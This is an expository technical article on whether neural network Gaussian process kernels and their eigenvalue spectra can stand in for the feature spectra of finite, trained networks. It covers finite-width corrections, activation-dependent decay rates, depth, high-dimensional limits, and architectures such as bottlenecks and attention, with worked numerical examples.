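# Neural network Gaussian processes as spectral proxies for trained networks

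## Network features, kernels and their spectra

A neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) is the limit that a neural network with random weights approaches as its layers grow wider. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel, or covariance function, gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs. For a fully connected network, the NNGP kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variances of the random weights, so one can compute it without building the network.

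Evaluating the kernel on a set of examples gives a matrix, whose eigenvalues are the kernel's spectrum. A finite network also has a spectrum, which describes the features that its hidden layers compute. The NNGP spectrum takes little compute to obtain and is a candidate stand-in, or spectral proxy, for the finite network's spectrum. A theorem relates the two spectra for networks whose hidden weights stay random. Training changes the hidden weights of most networks in use, and it is much less clear that a kernel derived for random weights still describes these networks afterwards.

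### Features and readout

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear activation function to the result. A common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A feedforward network arranges its neurons in layers, and in a fully connected network every neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as inputs. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

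Let the input x be a list of d numbers, and let the last hidden layer have N neurons. The outputs of those neurons, φ₁(x) to φ_N(x), are the features of x. The readout is the linear layer that turns them into the network's output:

f(x) = (v₁φ₁(x) + … + v_Nφ_N(x)) / √N

Dividing by √N keeps the output at a steady size as N grows. Everything nonlinear happens before the readout, so if the features stay fixed, training the readout is ordinary linear regression on N variables.

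The features of n inputs form an N × n matrix Φ. The feature Gram matrix, ΦᵀΦ/N, is n × n, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' features, divided by N. Many papers call it the conjugate kernel. Some also use that name for the NNGP kernel, which is unfortunate because the difference between the two is central to this subject. *Double-Descent Curves in Neural Networks*, by El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, calls the finite-width version the empirical NNGP kernel.

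A small example has three inputs, (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and two ReLU neurons without biases, whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron copies one coordinate of the input, or outputs zero if that coordinate is negative, so the features are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Taking inner products and dividing by the number of neurons, N = 2, gives a Gram matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (3, 3, 3), so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The other eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 2, and (1, 1, −2), with eigenvalue 0.

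The feature covariance matrix, ΦΦᵀ/N, compares neurons, whereas the Gram matrix compares inputs. This version does not subtract the mean of each feature. Here it has rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5), and its eigenvalues are 3 and 2, the same as the non-zero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The non-zero eigenvalues always match, because if ΦᵀΦu = λu, then multiplying both sides by Φ gives ΦΦᵀ(Φu) = λ(Φu). When λ is not zero, Φu is not zero either, so it is an eigenvector of ΦΦᵀ with the same eigenvalue. The two spectra differ only in their number of zero eigenvalues. The many results in random matrix theory about covariance matrices therefore carry over to Gram matrices.

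### What the eigenvalues control

Suppose gradient descent trains only the readout, on squared error, in very small steps. Let K = ΦᵀΦ/N be the feature Gram matrix, f the vector of outputs on the n training inputs and y the vector of labels. Each step changes the readout weights in proportion to −Φ(f − y)/√N, which changes the outputs in proportion to −ΦᵀΦ(f − y)/N = −K(f − y). After time t, the component of the error f − y along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ is therefore e^(−λt) times its initial size.

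An eigenvector is in effect a pattern of labels over the training set, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which the readout fits that pattern. In the small example, 5% of the error along (1, 1, 1) and 14% of the error along (1, −1, 0) remain after one unit of time. The error along (1, 1, −2) never changes, because the third input's features are the average of the other two inputs' features, and every possible readout therefore gives the third input the average of the other two outputs.

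Small nonzero eigenvalues cause a different problem. To produce a pattern of length one along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the readout needs weights whose squared length is at least 1/λ, which is 100 at λ = 0.01. Fitting label noise along such a direction also requires large weights, which then disturb the predictions at new inputs. The usual remedy is to assume some noise variance σ² and fit only the fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of each pattern. With σ² = 0.5, the example's readout recovers 86% of the pattern with eigenvalue 3 and 80% of the one with eigenvalue 2. It would recover about 2% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01.

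A reliable proxy for the feature spectrum would be useful because it would predict, before anyone trains a readout, how many patterns the readout can fit quickly and how many it can fit only slowly or with a lot of noise.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

The limit is due to Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of Toronto. In *Priors for Infinite Networks*, Neal (1994) studied Bayesian learning, which starts from a probability distribution over weights (the prior) and updates it on data. A prior over weights matters because of the distribution over functions that it implies, and Neal asked what happens to that distribution as the number of hidden neurons goes to infinity.

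In a network with one hidden layer, the output f(x) at a fixed input x is a sum of N terms of the form vᵢφᵢ(x)/√N. The weights are drawn independently with mean zero, and each neuron has its own, so the terms are independent and have the same distribution. If their variance is finite, the sum becomes Gaussian as N grows, by the central limit theorem. For several inputs, each neuron contributes a vector of values, one per input, and the vector version of the theorem makes the outputs jointly Gaussian in the same limit. This holds for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is by definition a Gaussian process.

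The same calculation gives the covariance. If the readout weights have variance one and there is no output bias, the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) is the expected value of φ(x)φ(x′) over the random weights of a single neuron. The matching entry of the feature Gram matrix is the average of φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′) over the network's N neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average tends to the expected value as N grows.

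With standard Gaussian weights and ReLU activations, the expectation has an exact formula. For the three inputs above, the resulting NNGP matrix has eigenvalues of about 3.14, 2.43 and 0.43, compared with 3, 2 and 0 for the two-neuron network. The two large eigenvalues are fairly close, given that two neurons are a very small sample and that the example's weights were chosen to give round numbers. The third non-zero eigenvalue is a qualitative error, because two features can produce at most two non-zero eigenvalues.

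In a later talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) pointed out that each neuron's share of the output goes to zero in the Gaussian limit, so hidden units are "individually of no importance". Neal contrasted this with heavy-tailed priors, under which some single neurons keep a significant effect and there can be "hidden features" to find in the data. This contrast reflects the concern that a Gaussian process leaves out feature learning.

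According to Neal's page for *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, the 1994 report is very similar to the second chapter of his thesis, which Springer published in revised form in 1996. Williams's *Computing with Infinite Networks* describes Neal's argument in the report as an existence proof that did not supply the covariance function needed to specify the process. Williams derived that function analytically for certain activation functions and weight distributions, which made it possible to predict with an infinitely wide network in time that grows as n³.

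More than twenty years later, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks by taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. Once the first layer is infinitely wide, the second layer's inputs are exactly a Gaussian process and its neurons are independent, so the central limit theorem applies again. Each layer's kernel can then be computed from the previous layer's by a fixed formula. The argument depends heavily on taking the limits in this order, although no real network has a first layer infinitely wider than its second.

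Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, removed that restriction and let all the layers grow together, possibly at different rates. This is harder to analyse because at any finite width the inputs to the second layer are only roughly Gaussian, and how quickly they become Gaussian could affect the next layer. Their proof replaces independence with exchangeability, a weaker property which means that reordering the neurons leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It then uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables. They also tested how close finite networks are to the limit by passing ten inputs through 2,000 random networks and comparing the outputs with samples from the Gaussian process. The distance between the two fell as width increased, and at equal width it was greater for deeper networks.

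All of these theorems compare a network with its infinite-width limit on a finite set of inputs whose size stays fixed as the width grows. They do not cover the case where the width and the number of training inputs are both large and similar in size.

### The neural tangent kernel

Nearly all of this literature also uses a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the NTK of two inputs as the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to all the network's weights. The readout weights contribute exactly the feature Gram matrix to this inner product, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. In the infinite-width limit, the NTK is the NNGP kernel plus a term for the learning done by the lower layers. When gradient descent trains every layer, the NTK plays the role that K played above, and Jacot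 and colleagues proved that at infinite width it stays constant during training. In the three-input example, with readout weights of 1 or −1, the NTK has eigenvalues 6, 4.5 and 1.5. The eigenvalue 1.5 belongs to (1, 1, −2), the pattern that no readout could fit, which becomes learnable when the hidden weights are trained too. For 512 handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the second pattern takes about forty times as long to fit as the first.

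### Counting examples, neurons and weights

Five symbols recur from here on:

- n is the number of examples.
- N is the width of the last hidden layer.
- d is the input dimension.
- γ = n/N is the width ratio.
- ψ = n/d is the dimension ratio.

In the proportional regime, n, N and d all grow while γ and ψ stay fixed. In the overparameterised limit, γ → 0, so width far exceeds the number of examples.

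People usually call a network overparameterised if it has more weights than training examples, as nearly all modern networks do. The overparameterised limit here requires more neurons in the last hidden layer than examples, which is a far stronger condition. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of N = 1500 neurons on n = 2000 examples of dimension d = 1000. It has about 1.5 million weights, or 750 per example, but γ = n/N is 1.33, far from the overparameterised limit. The feature Gram matrix has 2000 rows but is built from only 1500 features, so at least 500 of its eigenvalues, a quarter of the spectrum, are exactly zero at initialisation and throughout training.

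The confusion comes from the case where training changes only the readout, which is the setting El Harzli and colleagues study. The network then has N trainable weights, so "more parameters than examples" means the same as γ < 1. Training the hidden layer as well multiplies the number of trainable weights by about d, so the two conditions are no longer equivalent.

### Four things a match can mean

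Someone who reports that a network's spectrum matches the NNGP's may mean any of four things, and they are not equally demanding.

The loosest form of agreement is entry by entry, where each entry of the feature Gram matrix is close to the same entry of the NNGP matrix. For random hidden weights, El Harzli and colleagues show that each entry has the NNGP value as its mean and a variance that shrinks like 1/N. At N = 1500 the typical error is about 1/√1500, or 0.026, in units of the standard deviation of a single neuron's contribution. But a row of the matrix holds n such errors, and their combined length is about √(n/N), which is √γ. For 2000 examples this is 1.15 in the same units. The eigenvalues can therefore be badly off even when every entry is nearly right, and widening the network does not help if the training set grows in proportion.

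Two spectra agree in the bulk if their eigenvalue histograms, with each of the n eigenvalues given weight 1/n, coincide as the matrices grow. The theorem by El Harzli and colleagues on random features concerns this kind of agreement. At finite γ, the feature spectrum is a distorted version of the NNGP spectrum, and the distortion vanishes as γ → 0. However, a few eigenvalues barely affect the histogram, since moving one of 2000 shifts only 0.05% of its weight, however far that eigenvalue moves.

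The few eigenvalues outside the bulk, called outliers, need to be compared separately. A readout fits the patterns with large eigenvalues fastest, so one new outlier aligned with the labels can affect the result more than the entire bulk. Wang and colleagues saw such an outlier appear when they trained their network with a large learning rate. They also proved that the bulk of the feature spectrum keeps its limiting shape when gradient descent trains a sufficiently wide hidden layer and the readout is held fixed, and noted that this result does not rule out outliers.

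Eigenvectors are the most demanding case, and strictly speaking they are not part of the spectrum. If we swap the first and third inputs in the small example but leave the labels in place, the eigenvalues are still 3, 2 and 0, but the pattern that the readout cannot fit changes from (1, 1, −2) to (−2, 1, 1). Labels that were easy to fit before may now be impossible to fit. Two networks with identical spectra can therefore learn the same task at different speeds and with different errors, so forecasting test error from eigenvalues also requires an assumption about how the labels align with the eigenvectors.

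### Four things "trained" can mean

Training only the readout is the simplest case. The hidden weights keep their random initial values, so the features and their Gram matrix do not change. How closely this Gram matrix resembles the NNGP matrix depends only on the network's width.

In lazy training, gradient descent adjusts every layer, but the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation at initialization. Very wide networks with the usual scaling behave this way. The features hardly change, so their spectrum should hardly change either. But the speed of learning depends on the NTK, so the NNGP spectrum may describe a lazy network's features accurately and still give the wrong learning speeds for the network as a whole.

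Feature-learning gradient descent changes the features in a way that depends on the task. Width alone does not determine whether this happens. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture, the initial weights and γ = 1.33 fixed, and varied only the optimiser and the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent, and stochastic gradient descent with small steps, left the bulk of the spectrum unchanged. Large steps added an outlier. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, produced a heavy tail, with many eigenvalues far above the original bulk.

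Bayesian training computes the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. In the infinite-width limit, these predictions can be computed from the NNGP kernel by matrix algebra. Matthews and colleagues compared the NNGP's predictions with those of finite Bayesian networks with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, using a slow but accurate sampling method. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. They differed on the sixth, which concerned the drag of yacht hulls and had the most input variables, and there the finite network did better. Because the comparison was of predictions, it is only indirect evidence about features. Two of the five agreeing datasets had 100 training points, so γ was 2 and at least half of the eigenvalues of any single network's Gram matrix were zero. Predictions can evidently agree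 closely even when the smallest eigenvalues do not.

Whether the NNGP spectrum can replace a network's own depends on the kind of match needed and the kind of training the network had. The replacement involves two approximations, one between the NNGP kernel and the random features at the start of training, and one between those features and the trained ones. In Wang and colleagues' small-step runs, the second approximation held for the bulk of the spectrum, which stayed the same during training. However, the initial spectrum, from 1500 random features on 2000 examples (γ = 1.33), had 500 zero eigenvalues and was already far from the NNGP spectrum.

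## When the Gaussian process kernel exists and what its spectrum looks like

Using the NNGP spectrum as a proxy requires the kernel, which for a fully connected network can be computed by applying a single formula once per layer.

### Computing the kernel

Suppose the weights into each hidden layer have variance σ_w² divided by the layer's number of inputs, and the biases have variance σ_b². Let Q₁(x, x′) be the covariance between the two values that a first-layer neuron receives, before its activation function acts, when the network's inputs are x and x′. Because the weights are independent,

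Q₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

In the infinite-width limit the neurons of every later layer also receive Gaussian values, and Lee and colleagues compute their covariance from that of the layer before:

Qₗ₊₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)]

Here φ is the activation function, and u and v are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances Qₗ(x, x) and Qₗ(x′, x′), and covariance Qₗ(x, x′). Each step therefore uses only these three numbers per pair of inputs. At the last hidden layer, E[φ(u)φ(v)] is the NNGP kernel K(x, x′) if the readout weights have variance one and there is no output bias.

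For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, the arc-cosine kernel, which Lee and colleagues take from earlier work by Cho and Saul:

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = √(Q(x, x) Q(x′, x′)) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

The cosine of θ is the correlation between u and v. At θ = 0 the formula gives half the variance, since ReLU sets the negative half of the distribution to zero. At θ = π it gives zero, because no neuron is active for both inputs.

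Many activation functions have no such formula. For these, Lee and colleagues rescale all inputs to the same length, tabulate the expectation once on a grid of variances and correlations, and interpolate. After that, the computation grows only as the depth times n².

The alternative is to draw one very wide random network and use its feature Gram matrix as an estimate of the kernel. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the error of each entry by a constant times the sum of 1/√width over the hidden layers, so halving this bound takes four times the width. The proof requires activation functions with bounded slope, such as ReLU, and covers any network that can be written as a sequence of matrix multiplications and neuron-by-neuron nonlinearities, including recurrent networks, which reuse their weights. Sampling is therefore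 most useful for architectures whose kernel nobody has derived by hand.

The bound applies to each entry separately. Errors in the entries accumulate along each row, so a sampled network needs far more neurons than examples for its spectrum to estimate the kernel's well.

### One hundred orthogonal inputs

If a single ReLU layer with no biases and weights of variance one receives 100 orthogonal inputs of length one, each neuron receives an independent standard Gaussian value for each input. The formula then gives K = 1/2 for an input paired with itself (θ = 0) and K = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 for two different inputs (θ = π/2).

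The kernel matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and 0.159 everywhere else, so it equals 0.341 times the identity matrix plus 0.159 times the matrix of ones. Any pattern of labels that sums to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.341, and there are 99 independent patterns like this. The remaining eigenvector is the constant pattern (1, 1, …, 1), with eigenvalue 0.341 + 100 × 0.159, or about 16.3.

The large eigenvalue exists because ReLU features are never negative and so have a non-zero mean. The average of a rectified standard Gaussian is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and its square is the off-diagonal entry 0.159. All inputs share this mean, which makes their features point partly in the same direction. What remains after subtracting the mean is a fluctuation with variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341, independent from one input to the next. With tanh, whose outputs average zero, the off-diagonal entries would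 vanish and all 100 eigenvalues would be equal. With 200 orthogonal inputs instead of 100, the large ReLU eigenvalue would roughly double, to 32.2, and the others would stay at 0.341. (In a network of finite width the 99 equal eigenvalues spread out into a band.)

A readout on these features fits a constant shift of the labels 48 times as fast as any other pattern. The large eigenvalue also limits the learning rate, since gradient descent diverges when the step is too long for the steepest direction. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, used this to predict the largest workable learning rate. In high dimension most pairs of inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the top eigenvalue divided by n is close to the kernel's value for orthogonal inputs (here, 16.3/100 is close to 0.159). The predicted limit is one over that kernel value. When they trained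 only the readout, the prediction agreed closely with the limits they found by trial on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). When they trained all layers and used the NTK instead, the prediction was rougher and usually too low. Both results depended on centring the images and scaling them to equal length.

### Eigenvalues that do not depend on the sample

The eigenvalues of a kernel matrix depend on the particular inputs. To describe the kernel itself, we replace the sum over inputs with an average over the distribution they come from. The kernel then maps a function f to the function whose value at x is the average of K(x, x′)f(x′) over random x′. The eigenvalues of this map are the Mercer eigenvalues, and its eigenfunctions take the place of the label patterns. If d stays fixed and n grows, the largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, divided by n, converge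 to the largest Mercer eigenvalues. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (2022) credits this result to Koltchinskii and Giné.

The sphere is the standard test case. For inputs of equal length, the NNGP kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between the inputs. All such kernels have the same eigenfunctions on the sphere, the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree ℓ. Degree 0 is the constant function, degree 1 contains the linear functions, and higher degrees oscillate faster. The kernels of two such networks can therefore differ only in their eigenvalues for each degree.

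How fast these eigenvalues fall with ℓ depends on how smooth the activation function is at zero. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026), in *Beyond ReLU*, define the smoothness s as the order of the first derivative that jumps there. ReLU is continuous but its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so s = 1. The standard ELU, which replaces ReLU's flat half with an exponential curve, has a continuous slope and a jump in the second derivative, so s = 2. For networks with random biases, and inputs of dimension d, they prove the following rates:

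| Activation function | NNGP eigenvalue at degree ℓ | NTK eigenvalue at degree ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU (s = 1) | ℓ^−(d+2) | ℓ^−d |
| ELU with α = 1 (s = 2) | ℓ^−(d+4) | ℓ^−(d+2) |
| tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU (infinitely smooth) | faster than any power | faster than any power |
| Polynomial | zero above some degree | zero above some degree |

On the ordinary sphere (d = 3), doubling the degree divides a ReLU network's NNGP eigenvalue by about 32 and its NTK eigenvalue by about 8. The NTK eigenvalue shrinks less because the NTK involves the derivative of the activation function, which is one order rougher. Training only the readout therefore fits fine detail much more slowly than training every layer, even at infinite width.

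Biases affect the kernel's spectrum in shallow networks. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the kernel's eigenvalues are zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards, because ReLU is the sum of x/2, which can only produce linear functions, and |x|/2, which can only produce even ones.

These rates describe the far tail of the spectrum, which no dataset reaches in high dimension. Yang and Salman prove that for large d the eigenvalue of degree k is about Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/dᵏ, where Φ(t) is the kernel as a function of the cosine t between two inputs and Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th derivative. About dᵏ/k! eigenfunctions share that eigenvalue, so degree k accounts for a total of Φ⁽ᵏ⁾(0)/k!, the k-th coefficient of Φ's Taylor series. For one ReLU layer without biases, the series begins 0.159 + 0.25t + 0.080t², and its coefficients sum to 0.5. Constant functions therefore carry 32% of the variance of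 a random network's output, linear functions 50%, quadratic functions 16%, and everything else about 2%.

### What depth does to the spectrum

For activation functions with s between 1 and infinity, adding layers does not change the decay rate. Holzmüller and Schölpple conclude that in this respect the kernel limit cannot explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones. Their result extends Bietti and Bach's earlier finding for ReLU.

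The rest of the spectrum does depend on depth. In the 100-input example, setting σ_w² = 2 in the later hidden layers keeps the diagonal of the kernel matrix at 1/2. The correlation between two different inputs is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. From one layer to ten, the large eigenvalue grows from 16.3 to 43.6, which is 87% of the total, and the other 99 shrink from 0.341 to 0.064 each, so a ten-layer random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function on these inputs.

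*Spectral complexity of deep neural networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) sorts activation functions by the slope of the one-layer kernel at identical inputs, with the variance of every layer normalised to one. If the slope is below 1, as for GELU, each layer pulls nearby inputs together and the random function approaches a constant exponentially fast with depth. If the slope is above 1, as for tanh, each layer pushes nearby inputs apart and the variance moves to higher degrees. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, and its variance stays at low degrees at any depth. In simulations on the ordinary sphere, the two lowest degrees held up to 99% of the variance of deep ReLU networks.

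The kernel depends on the weight and bias variances as well as the activation function. For tanh, Lee and colleagues describe an ordered phase, in which the shared biases dominate and all inputs become alike, and a chaotic phase, in which the weights dominate and similar inputs become dissimilar. Their NNGP classifiers performed best near the boundary between the two phases. Away from it, the kernel approaches its limit as depth increases, until rounding errors hide the remaining difference and accuracy falls to chance.

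Yang and Salman used the spectrum to examine a claim by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that random networks have a "simplicity bias", producing a few simple functions far more often than others. They drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and reduced each to a yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs. One function made up more than 10% of the sample when the networks used ReLU, but no function appeared twice when they used erf, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh, with weight variance 4.

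The NNGP eigenvalues account for both results. A random network's output is a sum of eigenfunctions with random Gaussian coefficients, whose variances are the eigenvalues. For the ReLU network, the constant function accounted for more than 80% of the variance, so most samples were nearly constant, and many became identical when rounded to yes or no. For a 32-layer erf network with weight variance 4, all the non-zero eigenvalues were equal, so the network has no bias among odd functions. The simplicity bias therefore depends on the architecture and weight variance. For fully connected networks in general, Yang and Salman could prove only a weak form of the bias, in which the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next.

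They also found that higher degrees reach their largest share of the variance at greater depths. The Taylor coefficients of the bias-free ReLU kernel show this on a small scale. Degree 2 has its largest share with one hidden layer. Degree 3 has no share with one layer, 2.9% with two, 3.6% with three and 3.4% with four. Moderate depth creates higher-degree terms by composing lower ones, but further depth shifts the variance towards the constant term.

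### When the dimension grows with the data

The convergence to Mercer eigenvalues assumes that the number of examples n is large and the input dimension d is fixed. When n and d are of similar size, the kernel matrix behaves differently. El Karoui (2010), in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices*, studied matrices with entries f(x · x′/d) for a smooth function f. In the simplest case, the inputs have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one. The paper's theorem also allows correlated coordinates, provided the variance in every direction stays bounded, and it requires slightly more than four finite moments.

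The argument is a Taylor expansion of each entry. For an input paired with itself, x · x/d is close to 1. For two different inputs, x · x′/d is a random number of size about 1/√d, so only the behaviour of f near 0 matters. The constant term f(0) puts the same number in every entry, and the linear term contributes f′(0) x · x′/d. The quadratic terms have size 1/d. Their average slightly changes the constant, and El Karoui shows, with some effort, that their fluctuations do not affect the eigenvalues in the limit. The cubic terms are small enough to ignore. On the diagonal, however, the true entry is f(1), while the first two terms supply only f(0) + f′(0). The difference is the same for every input, so it adds a multiple of the identity matrix:

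K ≈ f(0) 11ᵀ + f′(0) XXᵀ/d + [f(1) − f(0) − f′(0)] I

Here 11ᵀ is the all-ones matrix and X is the n × d input matrix. The approximation is strong enough that every eigenvalue converges, as do the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are separated from the rest.

For one ReLU layer and inputs of length √d, the three coefficients are 0.159, 0.25 and 0.091. For orthogonal inputs, XXᵀ/d is the identity, so the last two coefficients add up to the 0.341 of the earlier example. For n = 2000 random inputs of dimension d = 1000, the sizes Wang and colleagues used, XXᵀ/d has rank 1000, and its non-zero eigenvalues lie between (√2 − 1)² and (√2 + 1)² by the Marchenko-Pastur law for sample covariance matrices. The NNGP matrix therefore has one eigenvalue near 318 from the constant pattern, about 1000 between 0.13 and 1.55 from linear functions of the input, and about 1000 at 0.091.

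That last number contains all the nonlinearity of the network. A quadratic function of the input and pure label noise both lie mostly along directions where the kernel has the same small eigenvalue, so the kernel cannot separate them. A readout can still memorise nonlinear labels, but it generalises as a linear model.

According to *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024), this approximation by a linear kernel holds in its strong form only when n and d are proportional. When n grows as d^q, the kernel should resolve polynomials up to degree q, rounded down, because there are about dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of degree k and the data must outnumber them. Only the higher-degree terms reduce to a multiple of the identity. For one ReLU layer, the smallest eigenvalues would fall from 0.091 to 0.011 once n is well above d², since the quadratic term then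 separates from the rest.

Proofs of this pattern exist for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a cube. Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar (2025), in *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices*, give a simpler proof for both cases and also treat Gaussian data that vary more in some directions than in others. For these Gaussian data, they show that polynomials up to degree 4q/3, rounded down, are enough to approximate the kernel matrix, which improves on the best earlier bound of 2q. They also show that their choice of polynomials cannot do better than 4q/3, so reaching the conjectured q will require a different expansion.

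These results may not apply well to real data. El Karoui pointed out that inputs drawn from these models are almost orthogonal and lie close to a sphere, which may not be true of real inputs. The follow-up paper, *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010), considers data made up of a structured signal plus high-dimensional noise. The kernel matrix then behaves like that of the signal alone, with a slightly different kernel, so the kernel's nonlinearity can still have an effect.

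MNIST seems to be closer to the second case. Its images have 784 pixels, and 50,000 examples is about 784 to the power 1.6, so if the data were evenly spread, the kernel could learn only linear functions. Yet the ReLU NNGP of Lee and colleagues, trained on 50,000 examples, classified 98.8% of test digits correctly, much better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Kaushik and colleagues likewise compare n with an effective dimension, the trace of the data's covariance matrix, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

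### Which networks have a Gaussian limit

So far the network has been fully connected, with all layers wide and weights of finite variance. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) give a condition that helps with other cases in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*. If the hidden weights are fixed and the readout weights are drawn from a Gaussian, the outputs are exactly Gaussian at any width, and their covariance is the feature Gram matrix. If the hidden weights are random too, the outputs follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible Gram matrix, and they prove that such a mixture is Gaussian only if the Gram matrix is always the same. A Gaussian limit therefore requires the Gram matrix to stop being random as the network widens. A spectral proxy requires this too, since otherwise each random network has its own spectrum even at infinite width.

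Independent weights with finite variance lead to a Gaussian limit whatever their distribution, under mild conditions on the activation function. *A ZeNN Architecture to Avoid the Gaussian Trap* (Carvalho, Costa et al., 2025) expresses this through cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian from the third onwards. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the third cumulant of the output shrinks as 1/√N and the fourth as 1/N. The Gaussian limit also depends on all neurons' outputs being scaled equally. Carvalho et al. multiply the j-th neuron's output by a fixed factor that falls as a power of j, and the sum then converges to a random function that need not be Gaussian.

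Heavy-tailed weights with infinite variance break the limit in a different way. In the readout, a few huge weights dominate the sum at any width, which is the behaviour Neal contrasted with the Gaussian case, and the covariance that would define the kernel is infinite. In the hidden layer the outcome depends on the activation function. ReLU passes on the huge values, so the averages in the Gram matrix never settle, whereas tanh keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, and they do. (Heavy tails can also develop during training in networks that start with Gaussian weights.)

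**Bottlenecks.** Some networks, including many autoencoders, have a narrow layer between wide ones. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that if the narrow layer keeps its width while the others grow, the limit is a deep Gaussian process: one random Gaussian function applied to the output of another. The few values that pass through the bottleneck stay random, and so does the Gram matrix after it. The network's outputs, which are independent of each other in the ordinary limit, therefore remain dependent after a bottleneck. Narrowing a layer improved the model's likelihood on three example datasets.

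Widening the bottleneck removes the effect. Pleiss and Cunningham prove that deep Gaussian processes become ordinary Gaussian processes as their layers widen, even though each layer can already represent any function at width one. In their experiments, deep Gaussian processes often predicted best at a width of 1 or 2.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and its width is the number of filters, or channels. Agrawal et al. cite proofs of the Gaussian limit by Garriga-Alonso et al. and Novak et al. The limit exists with or without pooling, which averages each channel over positions before the readout, but pooling changes the kernel.

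Consider images with two positions, filters that cover one position at a time, and no biases. One image has a patch of length one on the left and nothing on the right, and the other is its mirror image. Without pooling, the readout has separate weights for each position, so the kernel compares left with left and right with right. The kernel between the two images is therefore zero, and both eigenvalues of the 2 × 2 kernel matrix are 1/4. With pooling, the two images have identical features, so no readout can tell them apart, and the eigenvalues are 1/4 and 0. In the limit, the unpooled kernel is the same whether the network shares filters across positions or has separate filters at each one.

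Convolutional kernels still differ from fully connected ones in what they learn easily. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can avoid the usual steep growth in the number of examples needed as the input dimension rises, if the target depends only on small neighbourhoods of the input.

**Attention.** Attention layers in transformers compare every position in a sequence with every other. Each comparison yields a score, the inner product of two vectors of length N, divided by √N. The scores determine how much each position contributes to the output. With random weights, the inner product is a sum of N terms of random sign, so the score stays random however large N becomes. In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) prove that the output is Gaussian for fixed scores but a mixture of Gaussians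 when the scores are random. Their simulations at finite width agree.

There are two known ways to restore the Gaussian limit. One is to divide the attention scores by N instead of √N, which sends them all to zero, but then the layer averages all positions without comparing them. The other is to let the number of heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism, go to infinity, so that the randomness in their scores averages out. Sakai and colleagues note that practical models use between 1 and 128 heads. Since the heads are independent at initialization, the fluctuations of the Gram matrix should shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of heads, and with 64 heads they would still be about an eighth as large as with one. The infinite-head kernel therefore only approximates a random transformer's spectrum, and widening the layers does not improve the approximation.

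## How finite width changes the spectrum

The layer-by-layer formula gives the kernel of an infinitely wide network. A network with N neurons in its last hidden layer only approximates this kernel, and the error spreads out the eigenvalues in a predictable way.

### An average over N neurons

If the hidden weights are random and the earlier layers are infinitely wide, the feature Gram matrix is an estimate of the kernel matrix from a sample of N independent neurons. In the appendix to their paper, El Harzli and colleagues give the exact variance of each entry:

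Variance = ( E[φ(u)²φ(v)²] − K(x, x′)² ) / N

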